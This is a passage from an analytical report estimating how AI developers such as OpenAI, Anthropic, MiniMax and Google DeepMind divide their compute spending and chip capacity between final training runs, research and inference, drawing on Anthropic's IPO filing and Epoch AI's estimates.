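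Denain and Wu ran the calculation 50,000 times, drawing values at random from such ranges. In each run they applied the same utilisation and price to every model, because they regard both as market conditions at the time. This choice is cautious because it prevents errors in these values from cancelling out across models.

Reinforcement learning is a weak point in the calculation. It involves generating a lot of text, which lowers utilisation, and the study puts that utilisation at 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. The middle of the appendix's range is about a third of the middle of the main text's, so using it would triple the estimated cost of reinforcement learning. If a model used a tenth as many operations in reinforcement learning as in pre-training, its total training cost would rise by about 40%. Even if all of MiniMax's training costs rose by 40%, final runs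 would still make up less than a third of its research and development compute.

The OpenAI figure depends mostly on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence on the machines that trained it than on the number of operations used, so it multiplied an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s by 90 to 165 days and by $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, out of roughly $480 million for all of OpenAI's final training runs in the period. The estimates for other models are much less certain, and the high estimate for Sora Turbo, a video model, is 100 times the low one. Even if every assumption about GPT-4.5 were at the top of its range, the model would have cost $1.2 billion, a quarter of the year's spending on research and development compute.

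Z.ai's disclosed spending covers fees to outside compute suppliers but not hardware the company owns. Its true research budget was therefore somewhat larger, and the share spent on final runs was somewhat smaller.

### Do followers need fewer experiments?

Denain and Wu also tested whether companies that trail the leaders spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. These companies should need fewer experiments because they can read what others have published, train on the output of better models, or learn that something is possible. If so, copying a frontier model would cost much less than developing one.

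MiniMax seems to fit, and Denain and Wu point to Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude to train on. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies, with wide error bars on each.

MiniMax's figures are weak evidence because much of its higher share comes from Hailuo 02, a video model, and conversations with Claude are very unlikely to have helped train it. MiniMax did not disclose enough to estimate that model's training cost precisely, and the estimate ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, final runs take 12.2% of MiniMax's research and development compute, about the same as at Z.ai. That figure is too low because it excludes Hailuo's training runs but still counts the research behind them. Hailuo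 brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue, and if it took the same proportion of the research budget, the corrected share would be about 18%. This is still higher than Z.ai's, but the gap is small compared with the uncertainty.

### Dollars are not operations

A dollar spent on final training runs tends to buy more operations than a dollar spent on research, because final runs keep chips busy while experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Denain and Wu warn that their shares measure only spending. If final runs performed three times as many operations per dollar as the other work, they would account for 24% of operations at OpenAI, 30% at Z.ai and 47% at MiniMax. To account for most of the operations, they would have to perform 3.4 times as many per dollar as the other work at MiniMax, and more than nine times as many at OpenAI. The finding that final runs account for a minority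 of operations is therefore safe for OpenAI but much less so for MiniMax.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put the final run's share of development compute much higher, typically at 45%. It estimated that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. Part of its evidence came from developers' accounts of older models. For instance, OPT-175B's developers put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run, and the smaller versions of BLOOM took about 63% of that project's compute. The new shares imply multiples of 4.4 for MiniMax, 8.1 for Z.ai and 10.4 for OpenAI, all above the 2024 range. However, the 2024 study covered the work leading to a particular model, whereas a company's research budget also pays for ideas that fail and for models that will appear years later.

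*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicts how many models will exceed various compute thresholds. It uses Dean's figure of 40% for the share of compute that goes to training released models, while noting that public estimates vary widely. At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs took about 7% of all compute spending, including inference. Even if those runs performed three times as many operations per dollar as everything else, they would account for only 19% of the operations. These figures cover one company in one year, but a forecast that starts from 40% may assign released models at least twice the compute they actually get.

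### Where the 1:4 ratio comes from

In 2024, OpenAI spent $2.80 on research and development for every dollar it spent on inference. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, by contrast, report a ratio of training to inference compute of approximately 1:4, and they expect it to shift further towards inference. If that ratio applied to AI companies, inference would take 80% of their compute.

The ratio comes from a single experiment that did not involve serving customers. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite it in a passage on decentralised training, and it comes from INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained by reinforcement learning on computers around the world. "Inference" in the ratio means generating practice answers to mathematics and coding problems, which volunteers' machines did. This was part of training, so a company doing the same work would probably book both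 sides of the ratio under research and development.

The ratio also leaves out most of the compute used to build INTELLECT-2, because Prime Intellect started from an existing model, QwQ-32B, and did not count the compute used to train it. The ratio would also be different if the developer had chosen different problems for the same model. The software generated sixteen answers to each problem and discarded them all if they earned the same score, since the model could learn nothing from them. By the usual rules of thumb, generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on it, so a ratio of 1:4 corresponds to about twelve tokens generated for each one used in training.

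By coincidence, OpenAI's 2024 figures give almost the same number if one compares only the $480 million it spent on final training runs with the $1.8 billion it spent on inference. That comparison omits the other $4.5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute.

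## What Anthropic's stock-market filing shows

Anthropic has published accounts under US securities law, which OpenAI has not yet done. According to those accounts, serving paying customers made up no more than 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's leaked accounts suggest a much higher share, about 40%, for 2025.

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. Most of the form is the prospectus that investors read. It must contain audited annual accounts, the main risks to the business, important contracts and management's explanation of why revenue and costs changed. The form does not require a company to disclose how it divides its computing power. Compute appears in Anthropic's prospectus because it is the company's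 biggest expense, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* points out.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October without third-quarter results, and some readers accused the company of hiding them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, replied that the 26 days since the quarter ended were too few to prepare quarterly accounts to the required standard, and he expected the results in the next amendment. The results appeared on 2 November. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November and gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company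 sold the shares at $83, and trading began on 19 November.

The filing is better evidence than a leak mainly because investors can sue Anthropic, its directors and its underwriters over important errors in it. Everyone can also read the same document, including its definitions, whereas the notes to OpenAI's leaked accounts are not public. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the SEC requires a company to publish its earlier confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares, so outsiders can eventually check a leaked draft too.

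A filing still deserves some scepticism. The cover carries a standard notice that the SEC has not ruled on its accuracy, and US rules allow half-year and quarterly accounts to go unaudited. The company also chooses which figures to emphasise. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* remarks that Anthropic was particularly eager to highlight its compute spending, which fell as a share of sales from 251% in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026.

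### Where compute sits in the accounts

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* explains that compute appears in three of Anthropic's main cost lines. Cost of revenue is what Anthropic spends to run Claude for paying customers. Research and development is mostly compute for training and research, along with the company's own use of Claude. Sales and marketing includes the fees that cloud companies and other partners take for reselling Claude, and probably the cost of free use.

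The filing also gives a single total for compute and infrastructure across all workloads. Anthropic does not publish the full breakdown by use, but an analyst can work out limits on each use from this total and the cost of revenue. The first three rows of the table come from the filing, and the last two are Tom's Hardware's estimates.

| $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
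| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Cost of revenue | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free use, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

For the first half of 2026:

- paying customers: at most 2.38 / 8.95 = 27%
- all serving, including free use: at most (2.38 + 0.64) / 8.95 = 34%
- training, research and internal use: at least 66%

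The 27% is an upper limit because cost of revenue can include non-compute costs, such as customer support. If those costs were $0.2 billion, paying customers would account for about 24% of compute spending.

The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives at most 44% for paying customers and at most 49% for all serving, which leaves at least 51% for everything else. Anthropic's compute spending rose by $6.62 billion between the two periods, and cost of revenue accounted for $1.36 billion, or 21%, of the increase. Revenue grew 14-fold, while the share of compute spending that went to serving customers fell.

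Tom's Hardware's upper estimate of the cost of free use is very unlikely to be too low for the first half of 2025, because it is about as large as Anthropic's entire spending on sales, marketing and distribution partners in that period (10% of revenue, or about $0.12 billion). In 2026 that spending had grown to 19% of revenue, or about $3.1 billion, and the estimate covers only about a fifth of it. The rest is presumably largely partner fees, since *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports that 48% of revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For serving to reach half of compute spending, free use would have to cost $2.1 billion, which seems implausible because that is more than three times the estimate and about two-thirds of all spending on sales, marketing and partners.

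A more serious uncertainty is how Anthropic divides the cost of shared chips among its expense lines. The company calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it splits the cost. Suppose it kept a tenth of its capacity, worth $0.9 billion, idle in case customers needed it, and recorded the cost under research. Counting that reserve as serving would raise the upper limit on serving's share from 34% to 44%. The majority would still go to other uses, but by a much smaller margin.

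### The third quarter

The amendment of 2 November added figures for the third quarter. Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari*, relaying a CNBC report, says compute and infrastructure costs were $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. That implies a rise from about $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion. Subtracting the first half of 2026 leaves roughly $9.8 billion for the third quarter. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the quarter's costs at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

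Press accounts of the filing give enough totals, ratios and growth rates to reconstruct most of the quarterly series. The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 also relies on the full-year compute total from a leaked draft.

| Quarter | Revenue, $ billion | Compute and infrastructure, $ billion | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.4 | 0.9 | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.8 | 1.4 | $0.57 |
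| Q3 2025 | 1.4 | 2.0 | $0.67 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.0 | 3.0 | $0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 9.8 | $1.73 |

Revenue per dollar of compute rose for five straight quarters and then fell. In the third quarter of 2026, compute costs grew by about 75% while revenue grew by 47%, and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. If compute had stayed at 48% of revenue, it would have cost about $8.1 billion, and the company would have made a profit of about $1.1 billion.

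The fall has at least two possible explanations, both consistent with warnings in the filing. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and records the expense when the chips become available, whether or not customers are ready to use them, so a large delivery raises costs before it raises revenue. The company also fills gaps with short-term compute, which typically costs more per unit, and it warns in the prospectus that it could use more of it.

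Anthropic's computing power grew roughly as fast as its bill if early deliveries explain most of the jump, but much more slowly if expensive short-term rentals do. For example, if half of the third-quarter bill, $4.9 billion, paid for short-term capacity at twice the usual price, and the company had rented none the quarter before, its computing power would have grown by about a third rather than three-quarters.

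### Shares of money and shares of computing power

The same price difference can make a use's share of spending differ from its share of computing power. In the example above, the short-term half of the bill buys only a third of the computing power. If Anthropic used the short-term capacity to serve customers and the rest for research, serving would take 50% of the money but 33% of the computing power. If it did the reverse, serving would still take 50% of the money but 67% of the computing power.

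These examples assume that each line in the accounts is charged the actual price of the chips it used. If Anthropic instead charged every workload the same average price per unit of computing power, each line's share of spending would equal its share of computing power. Average pricing would suit a company that treats its compute as one pool, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that it uses this method. The 27% and 34% limits therefore apply to shares of spending, and they may be too high or too low for shares of computing power.

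Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, a Swedish article relaying the Financial Times, reports that only about 25% of Anthropic's capacity goes to paying customers and that the rest goes to research and training. If the figure comes from the filing, it is a share of spending, not capacity. The remainder also includes free use and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

Chip rental prices vary a lot. Anthropic's largest cancellable contract is with SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and rents out Nvidia chips. The contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, a blog post from July 2026, cites reports that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips, roughly double the spot market price. For one month, $3.1 billion would rent about 380,000 chips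 at Google's price or about 760,000 at the spot price. Converting Anthropic's spending into a number of chips therefore requires assuming a price in this range, or a lower one for capacity that Anthropic reserved years ahead.

### How earlier estimates held up

Before the filing, much of what outsiders believed about Anthropic's finances came from leaks and investor projections, which can now be checked against it. Anthropic's cloud spending in 2025 had been reported as $6.8 billion. According to Inc. Russia, the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September put compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion, and Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* gives the same amount, rounded. The earlier figure was about 7% lower, and some of that gap may be infrastructure that wasn't rented from cloud companies.

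Other reported figures were also close to those in the filing. Epoch AI had based its breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending on The Information's reporting, which included a $4.5 billion revenue projection. Augment Pulse collected figures for early 2026 that Anthropic had reportedly shared with investors.

| Figure | Reported earlier | In the filing or its drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spending, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion |
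| Revenue, 2025 | $4.5 billion (projection) | $4.6 billion |
| Revenue, Q1 2026 | $4.8 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Revenue, Q2 2026 | $10.9 billion (projection) | $11.6 billion |
| Operating profit, Q2 2026 | $559 million (projection) | $974 million |
| Revenue, Q3 2026 | $16.8 billion | $16.96 billion |

The leaked profit figure was the least accurate, as one would expect, because profit is a small difference between two large numbers. The leaked revenue and compute figures were within about 7% of those in the filing. That is a good reason to take similar leaks about OpenAI's totals seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust leaks about how compute is divided, because none of these checks covered that.

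With the corrected figure, Anthropic's 2025 compute spending rises from about 42% to 45% of OpenAI's, well below the 75% ratio for their year-end power capacity. Epoch AI suggested that growth late in the year explains part of this gap. The quarterly figures support this, since about 40% of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending came in the last three months.

Estimates of how developers divide their compute were less accurate for Anthropic. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* argues that if a developer's revenue grows faster than its compute, at least one of three things must happen: its margins rise, compute becomes more expensive, or it devotes more of its compute to inference. The post suggested that all three had been happening, and that inference probably took 50% or more of OpenAI's compute by mid-2026. At Anthropic, however, the share of spending that went to serving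 models fell.

Margins rose far more than was needed to make up for it. Anthropic took in $1.14 of revenue for every dollar of cost of revenue in the first half of 2025 and $6.84 a year later, which raised its margin from 12% to 85%. The post had estimated Anthropic's margin at 40% for 2025 and probably above 80% for its Fable model in 2026. The 2026 estimate fits the filing well. The 2025 estimate would require a margin of about 49% in the second half of that year, which is plausible given how quickly the margin was rising.

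Estimates of future commitments changed the most. Reuters reported in September that they totaled at least $518 billion, which Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, notes the company largely cannot cancel. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit*, described a later review of the draft that suggested up to $750 billion. The public filing of 26 October left the total blank, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites MarketWatch's estimate of up to $807 billion. The amendment a week later gave the total as $895.4 billion.

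The earlier numbers may have been correct when they were published, because Anthropic kept signing contracts and the estimates counted different things. For example, the maximum value of the SpaceX agreement rose from $84.5 billion in the September draft to $120.5 billion in the October filing. These sums cover many years of future payments, so they are a poor measure of how much compute Anthropic uses now. A more useful figure is the $69.8 billion due within 12 months, which is almost twice what the company would spend in a year at its third-quarter pace.

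Suppliers' filings can reveal such contracts earlier. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* noted that SpaceX's filing had disclosed a contract between Anthropic and xAI worth $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic published its own filing months later. By October the monthly price at full delivery had grown about two and a half times. SpaceX's disclosure was therefore good evidence that Anthropic was renting capacity on a large scale, but it soon became an unreliable measure of how much.

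### What remains undisclosed

The largest gap in the filing concerns the $5.93 billion or more that went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic does not separate the compute it uses to train models from the compute it uses to run them for its own staff, so readers cannot tell how much inference the company does in total. Serving accounts for no more than 34% of compute spending, but if half of the $5.93 billion paid for running models, whether to write code or to generate training data, inference of every kind would account for as much as 67%.

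In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models help build better models, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If he is right, investors have as much reason as safety researchers to want a figure for internal inference. A rise in internal inference from 5% of compute to 30% would be a major change in how the company works, but the published line items would not show it if training shrank by the same amount.

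Anthropic names its types of chip, including Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and processors from Nvidia and AMD, but gives no percentages for them and no capacity in gigawatts. The contract values are little help in estimating these figures, because the agreement with Amazon doesn't separate Trainium from other chips, and delivery under several contracts had barely begun.

Neither Grandhi nor Tom's Hardware reports a token total from the filing, which would help connect spending with use. Anthropic must count tokens closely, because usage-based billing, largely by the token, brought in 80% of first-half revenue. Without a total, the sixfold rise in revenue per dollar of serving cost could reflect cheaper processing, higher prices or customers choosing more expensive models.

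Serving costs may also understate how much customers wanted to use Claude. Anthropic states in the filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Cost of revenue reflects only the demand the company met, so it excludes requests customers held back because of usage limits and business Anthropic turned away.

However, Anthropic's own choices partly caused the shortage. If the company had moved a tenth of its training, research and internal compute to customers in the first half of 2026, it could have spent about 25% more on serving them. Each dollar spent on serving already brought in almost seven dollars of revenue on average, though additional customers might have paid less. Anthropic evidently valued the research more than the immediate sales. Serving's low share, 27%, is therefore compatible with very strong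 demand.

It is less clear whether demand still exceeded supply by the autumn. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47% just as the compute bill jumped, and Hindustan Times reports that businesses had begun to limit what their engineers spent on AI. Some of the slowdown was deliberate. Grandhi notes that in August Anthropic cut off customers who had violated its policies, and that these customers had brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue between January and September.

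## Estimates from chips and electric power

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The estimate is based mainly on the electric power available to OpenAI's data centres. Power figures avoid some of the accounting problems that affect spending figures, because a chip draws the same power however its cost is recorded. But power figures cover everything a developer can run, and inference is only part of that.

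### From gigawatts to chips at OpenAI

*A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's chief financial officer, gives the company's year-end power figures for 2023 to 2025. To estimate the number of chips from these figures, Epoch AI has to decide what the figures mean, which chips OpenAI was renting and how much power each chip needs.

Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power, which is what the computing equipment alone draws and what technology companies quote more often. If OpenAI meant the whole building, the computing equipment's power was the stated figure divided by 1.1 to 1.7. Epoch AI also allows for rounding and small errors in OpenAI's count. These adjustments change the figure for the end of 2025 from 1,900 megawatts to about 1,950, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291.

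OpenAI hasn't published a list of its chips, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity has the same mix as Nvidia's sales. It also assumes that chips stay in the fleet once they arrive, because OpenAI reportedly rents most of them on contracts lasting several years. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI adds 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sells a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s that need 1,000. The H100s account for 60% of the power needed to run all the chips sold, so OpenAI gets 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 of A100s, or 40,000 of each chip.

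Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI assumes that they start running half a quarter to two quarters after Nvidia records the sale. Nvidia began selling its more efficient Blackwell chips around the end of 2024, so a longer lag means that more of what OpenAI added in 2025 came from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

Epoch AI's figure for an H100 is 1,453 watts, which consists of 1,275 watts for the chip's share of its server's power plus about 14% for other computing equipment. One megawatt therefore runs about 688 H100s. Blackwell-generation GB200s do more arithmetic per watt, so a megawatt of them provides the equivalent of about 1,211 H100s.

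| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 384,000 | 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 917 |

Newer chips explain why OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year while its electric power only tripled.

Each estimate on Epoch AI's data page *AI Chip Users* (2026) is the median of many calculations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, 90% of the results fell between 1.25 million and 2.19 million.

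The chip mix alone could account for much of that range. OpenAI added 1,300 megawatts in 2025. If it had filled that capacity entirely with Hopper chips, it would have ended the year with about 1.28 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 1.96 million if it had used only GB200s. The true figure is presumably in between, though OpenAI is important enough to Nvidia that it may well have received new chips earlier than the average buyer.

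Epoch AI checked the result against OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It estimated how fast the company was spending at the end of each year and divided by the price of renting a chip. For example, it estimated that Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024. At $1.95 an hour per H100-equivalent, for all 8,760 hours in a year, that pays for about 209,000 H100-equivalents.

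| OpenAI, end of year | From power | From cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) | 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000) |
| 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14 to 2.41 million) |

The two methods use different evidence, so their agreement for 2025 supports the estimate, though some of that agreement is luck because either method could easily have been off by a third. For 2024, the spending method gives a result 32% higher than the power method. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its year-end power directly, whereas an annual bill doesn't show how much OpenAI spent in December. Prices could also explain some of the gap. The cost of renting an H100 for a year fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 during 2024, and if OpenAI was still paying older prices, it rented fewer chips than the spending method assumes.

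Nvidia's annual report allows a vaguer check on Epoch AI's estimate, which would give OpenAI about 13% of all the computing power Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. According to the report, an unnamed "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue through the cloud services it bought from Nvidia's customers. That description is consistent with a 13% share, but it would also be consistent with half or double that share.

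### Estimates for five developers

Epoch AI published estimates for the five American developers it believes have the most compute. The end-2024 figures come from its documentation.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
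| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | A power figure from OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | Counts of chips at known sites |

The estimate for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the most precise because most of its chips are in two data centre complexes near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. According to company statements, Colossus 1 has 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips, and Epoch AI estimates that 110,000 GB200s were running at Colossus 2. These chips are equivalent to 554,000 H100s, and Epoch AI adds about 61,000 H100-equivalents for smaller sites and rented capacity, for a total of about 615,000. SpaceXAI ranks fifth with either this total or the 635,000 given in Epoch AI's documentation, which allows for the possibility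 that some of the next group of chips at Colossus 2 were running by the end of the year.

The order of the top two is much less certain. OpenAI's median is 10% above DeepMind's, but DeepMind's interval extends well above OpenAI's.

### Why Google and Meta are the hardest cases

Google probably owns more AI compute than any other company. Epoch AI can estimate the total from chip sales, but it has little evidence on how much DeepMind uses. Google's chief financial officer said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, and that just over half would go there in 2026. It isn't clear whether these are shares of power, spending or computing capacity.

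Even a precise figure for Google Cloud wouldn't settle DeepMind's share. Google Cloud rents chips to outside customers, including Anthropic, but it also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. The other half of Google's compute supports DeepMind's research and the consumer versions of Gemini, along with advertising, search, maps and translation. Epoch AI therefore estimates DeepMind's share of each half separately:

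- chips Google owned at the end of 2025: 4.98 million H100-equivalents
- chips already running: 69% of these, or 3.42 million
- DeepMind's share: half × 35% + half × 57% = 46%
- DeepMind's compute: about 1.58 million

The 69% is plausible for a lag that is typically one quarter. Google's fleet grew about 3.7-fold in 2025, or 38% a quarter. At that pace, the chips a company owned three months ago make up only 72% of what it owns now.

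The 35% and 57% are mostly guesses. Epoch AI doubts that Gemini used more than a million H100-equivalents to serve businesses, since Anthropic led that market and probably used less than a million for all its inference. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share of Google Cloud's compute at 20% to 61%, and its share of the rest at 40% to 81%. The low ends of both ranges give DeepMind about 1.0 million H100-equivalents and the high ends give it 2.4 million, a range that covers nearly all of the published interval.

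Outside evidence doesn't narrow this much. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated that about 40% of all Google's compute went to training at DeepMind. If Google Cloud took another 50%, only 10% would remain for consumer Gemini, advertising and everything else, which is hard to believe. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also reported $16.8 billion in 2025 for a category of costs that is mainly shared AI research, not far below the $19.2 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development. Google's own chips cost it much less than rented Nvidia chips cost OpenAI, so DeepMind may have had at least as much research compute as OpenAI. But Alphabet's figure includes pay, data and some unrelated expenses, and the company doesn't publish how much of it went to compute.

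Meta's chips run both the systems that choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and the models built by Meta Superintelligence Labs, its frontier AI division. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 1.7 million were running. Epoch AI estimates that the lab uses about half of these, with a range of 33% to 81%, and adds a small amount of rented capacity. It calls this share "pretty rough" and cites little more than general statements by executives, SemiAnalysis's models and remarks on a podcast.

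Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, not generative AI. The lab could still have received most of the AI spending, because the core business also needs buildings and ordinary servers. For example, suppose 70% of capital spending went to AI and 51% went to the core business. If the core business's share included all the non-AI spending, which is 30% of the total, its recommendation systems would get only 21% of the total. Generative AI would get the remaining 49%, which is 70% of the AI spending.

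### Anthropic's power and its bill

Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity starts from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put that capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts because OpenAI had an interest in the comparison and no direct access to Anthropic's data centres.

Anthropic's compute spending for the year, however, was 42% to 45% of OpenAI's. Timing explains part of the gap. Anthropic spent about $3.0 billion on compute in the last quarter of 2025. If OpenAI's spending grew smoothly from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, it spent about a third of the 2025 total, or $5.5 billion, in the last quarter. Anthropic would then have spent 55% as much as OpenAI in that quarter.

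To reach three-quarters of OpenAI's power on 55% of its spending, Anthropic would have had to pay about a quarter less per megawatt. That is plausible because Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's Trainium2 chips and Google's TPUs, which are cheaper than Nvidia's chips. Trainium2 also provides less computing power per megawatt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates that about half of Anthropic's power went to Trainium2, which brings its computing power down to 68% of OpenAI's. The memo may still have overstated Anthropic's capacity, but cheaper chips could explain the conflict without that.

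Data on individual data centres gives some support to this estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. Another Amazon site in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, had about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic also rented many other chips from Amazon and Google, so a total of about a million H100-equivalents or more is reasonable. Raising Trainium2's share of Anthropic's power from 20% to 80% reduces the estimate only from 1.30 million H100-equivalents to 1.11 million.

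### Less than half of the world's AI compute

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. It estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips took one quarter to install, or about 12 million if they took two.

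Its later estimates support this, though not by a wide margin. The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million. Applying the two-quarter lag to Google's and Meta's chips as well as to the total raises the share to about 47%. Dividing the unadjusted 6.1 million by the lagged total of 12 million gives 51%, which is too high because a longer installation time would also leave Google and Meta with fewer running chips.

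A lot of inference could therefore be taking place outside these companies. Anyone can run openly released models on rented chips, and smaller developers serve their own customers. Other chips run recommendation systems or models for images, biology and robotics. Cloud companies also use some of the remaining chips to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which they resell. Epoch AI thinks this could add up to another 5% of the world total.

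Developers' shares of compute could change quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled their capacity each year while the world's tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years. Chips also move between developers. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, which was nearly half of what SpaceXAI had been using at the end of 2025. SpaceX has been adding chips fast enough that SpaceXAI still had more capacity by mid-2026 than before, but the table above was already well out of date.

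### What capacity shows about inference

Chip and power capacity set an upper limit on inference but don't show how much of that capacity is used for it. Epoch AI counts every chip available to a developer, including idle ones. It reported a roughly even split between research and inference at OpenAI in 2025, but based this on spending figures rather than chips or power.

To convert computing capacity into tokens, an outsider has to assume what share of it is used for inference, how large the model is, and what level of utilisation the chips reach. Suppose OpenAI used half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents for inference, on a model with 100 billion active parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, it could process about 37 trillion uncached tokens a day at 5% of peak speed, or 149 trillion at 20%. A model twice the size would halve both figures. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* similarly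 estimated how much AI use the world's chips could support by assuming that they were all serving one openly released model, Kimi K2.6. Such calculations are useful for assessing whether supply could meet some future demand, but they don't measure present use.

Epoch AI's total for OpenAI probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which could amount to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. All of that excluded compute is inference. If OpenAI used half its own compute for inference, adding that many chips would increase the compute that serves OpenAI's models by 50% and raise inference's share of the combined total to 60%.

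H100-equivalents are also a poor unit for inference, because they compare chips by peak arithmetic speed. Serving a model depends at least as much on how much memory a chip has and how fast it can read that memory and exchange data with other chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares chips with Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which is meant to reflect the work of AI agents. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site ixbt.com, explains that the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of cached context and about 1,000 new tokens to process.

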